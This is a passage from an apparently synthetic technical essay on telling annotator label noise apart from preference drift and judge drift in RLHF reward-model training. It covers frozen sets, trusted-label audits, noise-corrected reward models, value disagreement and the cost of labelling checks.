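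Agreement between annotators on the frozen set can also distinguish a higher flip rate from preference drift. In the first section's drift example, people's preferences reversed on 34% of comparisons, which also produces the 43%. But two annotators would still agree on 60% of the frozen comparisons, because their preferences are as strong as before. With a higher flip rate, they would agree on only 51%.

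*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) addresses this problem for products that a language model evaluates, where a falling score can mean that the product got worse or that the judging model changed. To tell these apart, Li has the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labeled items. Changes in the product cannot affect these scores, so any change in the gap between them and the human labels must come from the judge.

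The test works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and the chance that the bettor's money ever grows twentyfold is at most 5%. This bound, which again comes from a martingale argument, allows a developer to check the result after every item. A conventional test repeated after every new score raised a false alarm in 75% of Li's data streams that contained no change. An RLHF team that ran a separate 5% test each week would have about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in 20 weeks.

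A changed judge also distorts the product's scores, so both alarms may go off. Li's rule attributes the change to the judge if the judge's alarm goes off first, or within a set number of items after the product's alarm. When Li replaced one version of Gemini with another, the rule identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. After a switch to a stricter scoring prompt, it did so in 110 of 120 runs with the limit set at 300 items.

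People are harder to test with a frozen set because they may remember the comparisons. A frozen set also measures mistakes only on old kinds of comparison. If annotators skim the new policy's longer answers but still read the short old ones carefully, the flip rate will rise on the new comparisons used for training but stay the same on the frozen set.

Attention checks can also miss a decline in an annotator's performance. According to *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, the CIFAR-10H annotator who did worse in the second half of the session still got eight of ten checks right.

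### How far the comparisons have moved

The probability ratios used in importance weights measure policy shift without any labels, so careless labelling of the current batch cannot affect them.

The probabilities of each answer under the old and new policies are more useful when combined with the labels. If the labels disagree with the reward model more often than before, but only on answers that the old policy would rarely have written, the cause is probably connected with the new answers. It could be an inaccurate reward model, closer comparisons or more mistakes by annotators. If disagreement has also risen on answers that both policies would often write, a change of annotators or in their preferences is more likely.

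For long answers, this may leave hardly any familiar comparisons to check, because the ratios can be enormous even when the reward model can still judge the answers well. A large ratio is therefore a reason to collect trusted labels, but it doesn't show that the existing labels are right.

### Trusted labels on a small sample

Trusted labels come from people careful enough that their flip rate is close to zero. These people can still waver between similar outputs, so a single disagreement with an annotator doesn't prove that the annotator made a mistake. Two trusted labels per comparison are much more informative. In the running example, trusted people would agree with each other 79% of the time at a gap of 2 but only 53% at a gap of 0.5, so labelling about 26 comparisons twice would give an 80% chance of telling these two cases apart.

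The researchers behind *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* use a small audited set, in which each example has both a noisy and a trusted label, to correct a much larger noisy one. The method has three steps:

1. It estimates the flip rates from the audited set and the probability of each noisy label from the large set.
2. It combines the two to infer the more likely correct label, and assigns that label wherever the result is clear by a chosen safety margin.
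3. It sends the remaining examples to experts, or draws their labels at random from the estimated probabilities and redraws them in every pass of training.

In ordinary classification, annotators may miss one class more often than the other, which shifts the threshold for trusting a noisy label. In comparisons, that threshold normally stays at one half, so correcting for label noise mainly affects the size of the reward gap.

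The guarantees hold under covariate shift only if both sets adequately cover the same inputs and the flip rates for each input stay the same. An audit of the old policy's answers therefore provides little information about answers of a kind it almost never wrote. If such answers make up 2% of the old comparisons, a random audit of 500 comparisons will include about ten, too few for a useful estimate of their flip rate.

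The flip rates may also change with the policy. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes estimating labels for each step of a solution automatically, by having a model continue from that step. These labels are very sensitive to the model used. If the policy being trained writes the continuations, updating it changes the labelling as well as the answers, so an earlier audit no longer applies.

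A constant flip rate is easy to estimate because the squared error falls in proportion to 1/n₀, where n₀ is the number of audited labels. If the rate varies with the input, the proven bound on the error falls much more slowly. With ten input features and typical values of the other constants (smoothness 2 and complexity 2), halving the bound takes about 90,000 times as many audited labels. The bound applies to the largest error anywhere in the data, so the average error may fall faster.

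The simulation results also depend heavily on the size of the audit. One simulation combined 5,000 noisy labels with 1,000 or 2,000 audited ones, using 100 input features and a flip rate that varied with the input. The table shows how many percentage points each result was above the lowest possible error.

| Training data | 1,000 audited labels | 2,000 audited labels |
|---|---|---|
| Audited labels only | 12.8 | 3.0 |
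| Noisy labels only | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Both sets | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Both sets, plus 500 expert labels for unclear cases | 4.6 | 1.6 |

Without the extra expert labels, combining the sets was hardly better than using the better of the two. Combining helped more on 26,684 chest X-rays, where 12.6% of the automatically generated labels were wrong. The F1 score, a measure of how well a classifier finds the pneumonia cases, was 0.50 with the audited labels alone, 0.37 with the noisy ones and 0.56 with both. Training on entirely clean labels gave 0.57. But the audited and noisy sets came from a random split of the images, so they had the same distribution.

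*CleanRM* applies a similar idea to reward models, using trusted labels for 5% of the training data. For each answer, a small network estimates two flip rates, one for good answers marked bad and one for bad answers marked good. The network adjusts these rates until the corrected labels match the trusted labels on similar answers. The reward model then trains with a noise-corrected loss.

On the HelpSteer dataset, the method's scores explained 34% of the variation in the clean labels, compared with 29% for the best of the other methods. Using a single flip rate for every answer lowered this to 10%. The method's rewards also produced safer policies in tests with two language models.

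These experiments used ratings of single answers instead of comparisons, and simulated the labeling mistakes. The trusted labels also came from the same dataset as the noisy ones. If a new policy wrote answers unlike any in the trusted set, the matching step would still pair them with something, and the estimated flip rates could be wrong without warning. Auditing a fresh sample from the current policy would be safer than doing one large audit at the start.

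### What demonstrations add

Expert demonstrations are another source of trusted information. In *TREND*, Huang and colleagues added one to three demonstrations to their cycle of three reward models. The robot first learns to imitate the demonstrations. In later training, their share of each batch of the policy's data starts at half and falls to a quarter.

Demonstrations alone were not enough to match the full method. On the drawer-opening task with Gemini's labels, a method without label selection succeeded about 20% of the time, and adding demonstrations raised this to about 40%, less than half the full method's success rate. PEBBLE and RIME also did worse than the full method when given the same demonstrations. On two other tasks, where up to half of Gemini's labels were wrong, the full method also performed poorly.

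The demonstrations train the policy directly and aren't used to check labels, so these results don't show that the method can tell labeling mistakes from unfamiliar comparisons. In the main tests, Huang and colleagues flipped labels at a constant rate, which also leaves open whether it can.

Demonstrations could provide a check. Pairing a successful demonstration with a clip in which the robot clearly fails gives a comparison with a known answer. A reward model that scores the failure higher is wrong, and an annotator who prefers the failure has probably made a mistake. This works only while the policy still fails in obvious ways, and it helps little with choices between two good performances.

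### When disagreement reflects different values

All these measurements can go wrong if developers treat every minority vote as a mistake. *PluriHarms* (2026) attributes disagreement about harm partly to differences in perspective. In its tests, predictions tailored to individual annotators were considerably more accurate than predictions of a consensus. Ghafouri and colleagues used the same dataset to argue for removing inconsistent annotators. Both conclusions can be right, because some annotators hold stable minority views and others answer almost at random.

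Agreement with an authority, unlike repeat labels, can't tell these two groups apart. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), OpenAI's InstructGPT project used agreement with the researchers as one criterion for choosing annotators, with a soft cut-off at 75%. This fits OpenAI's stated aim of reproducing the researchers' own preferences. If the aim is to represent a wider public, the same rule excludes some of the people whose views the reward model should learn.

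Absolute ratings offer another way to represent such differences. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) give each answer an average reward and a spread that measures how much people's opinions of it vary. Comparisons alone can't determine both, because doubling every average and every spread leaves all win probabilities unchanged. They prove that if opinions follow a normal distribution, two extra judgments per answer, whether it exceeds a low standard and whether it exceeds a high one, are enough to determine both.

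Suppose the standards are at −1 and 1. If 84% of people think an answer exceeds the low standard and 16% think it exceeds the high one, its average reward is 0 and its spread is 1. Shares of 69% and 31% would give the same average but a spread of 2. Wrong labels can also increase the estimated spread. If people with a true spread of 1 got each judgment wrong 20% of the time, the estimate would be about 1.9. The method would then count careless labelling as a difference of opinion, so it also needs trusted ratings or repeated judgments.

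### What the extra labels cost

Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that basic checks add 5–10% to the cost of labelling. In their example, 10,000 labels at $0.50 each cost $5,000, and repeating 5% of them adds $250. They recommend placing at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and collecting at least 15–20 repeats per annotator. A more thorough study, with a second round of labelling after a week or two and interviews with annotators, adds 50% or more to the cost.

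Twenty repeats are enough to spot someone who answers at random on easy items, but not to measure one annotator's flip rate. An annotator with a fixed preference and a flip rate of 0.2 would match about 14 of 20 earlier labels, and one with a flip rate of 0.404 would match about 10. Chance often moves either count by two, so removing people based on these counts would lose some careful annotators. Pooling all 500 repeats gives a much more reliable estimate for the group.

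In the running example, a developer could add 150 labels on frozen comparisons for $75. If a trusted label cost $10, collecting two for each of 30 new comparisons would cost $600. Together with the 500 repeats, the checks would cost $925, nearly a fifth of the labelling budget.

That would be enough to separate the two extreme explanations, but a mixture is harder to detect. A gap of 1 with a flip rate of 0.34 also puts 43% of labels on the worse output. To distinguish this from a gap of 0.5 with a flip rate of 0.2, the developer would need two trusted labels on each of about 330 comparisons. These would cost $6,600, which is more than the original labels, and would cover only one kind of comparison from one version of the policy.
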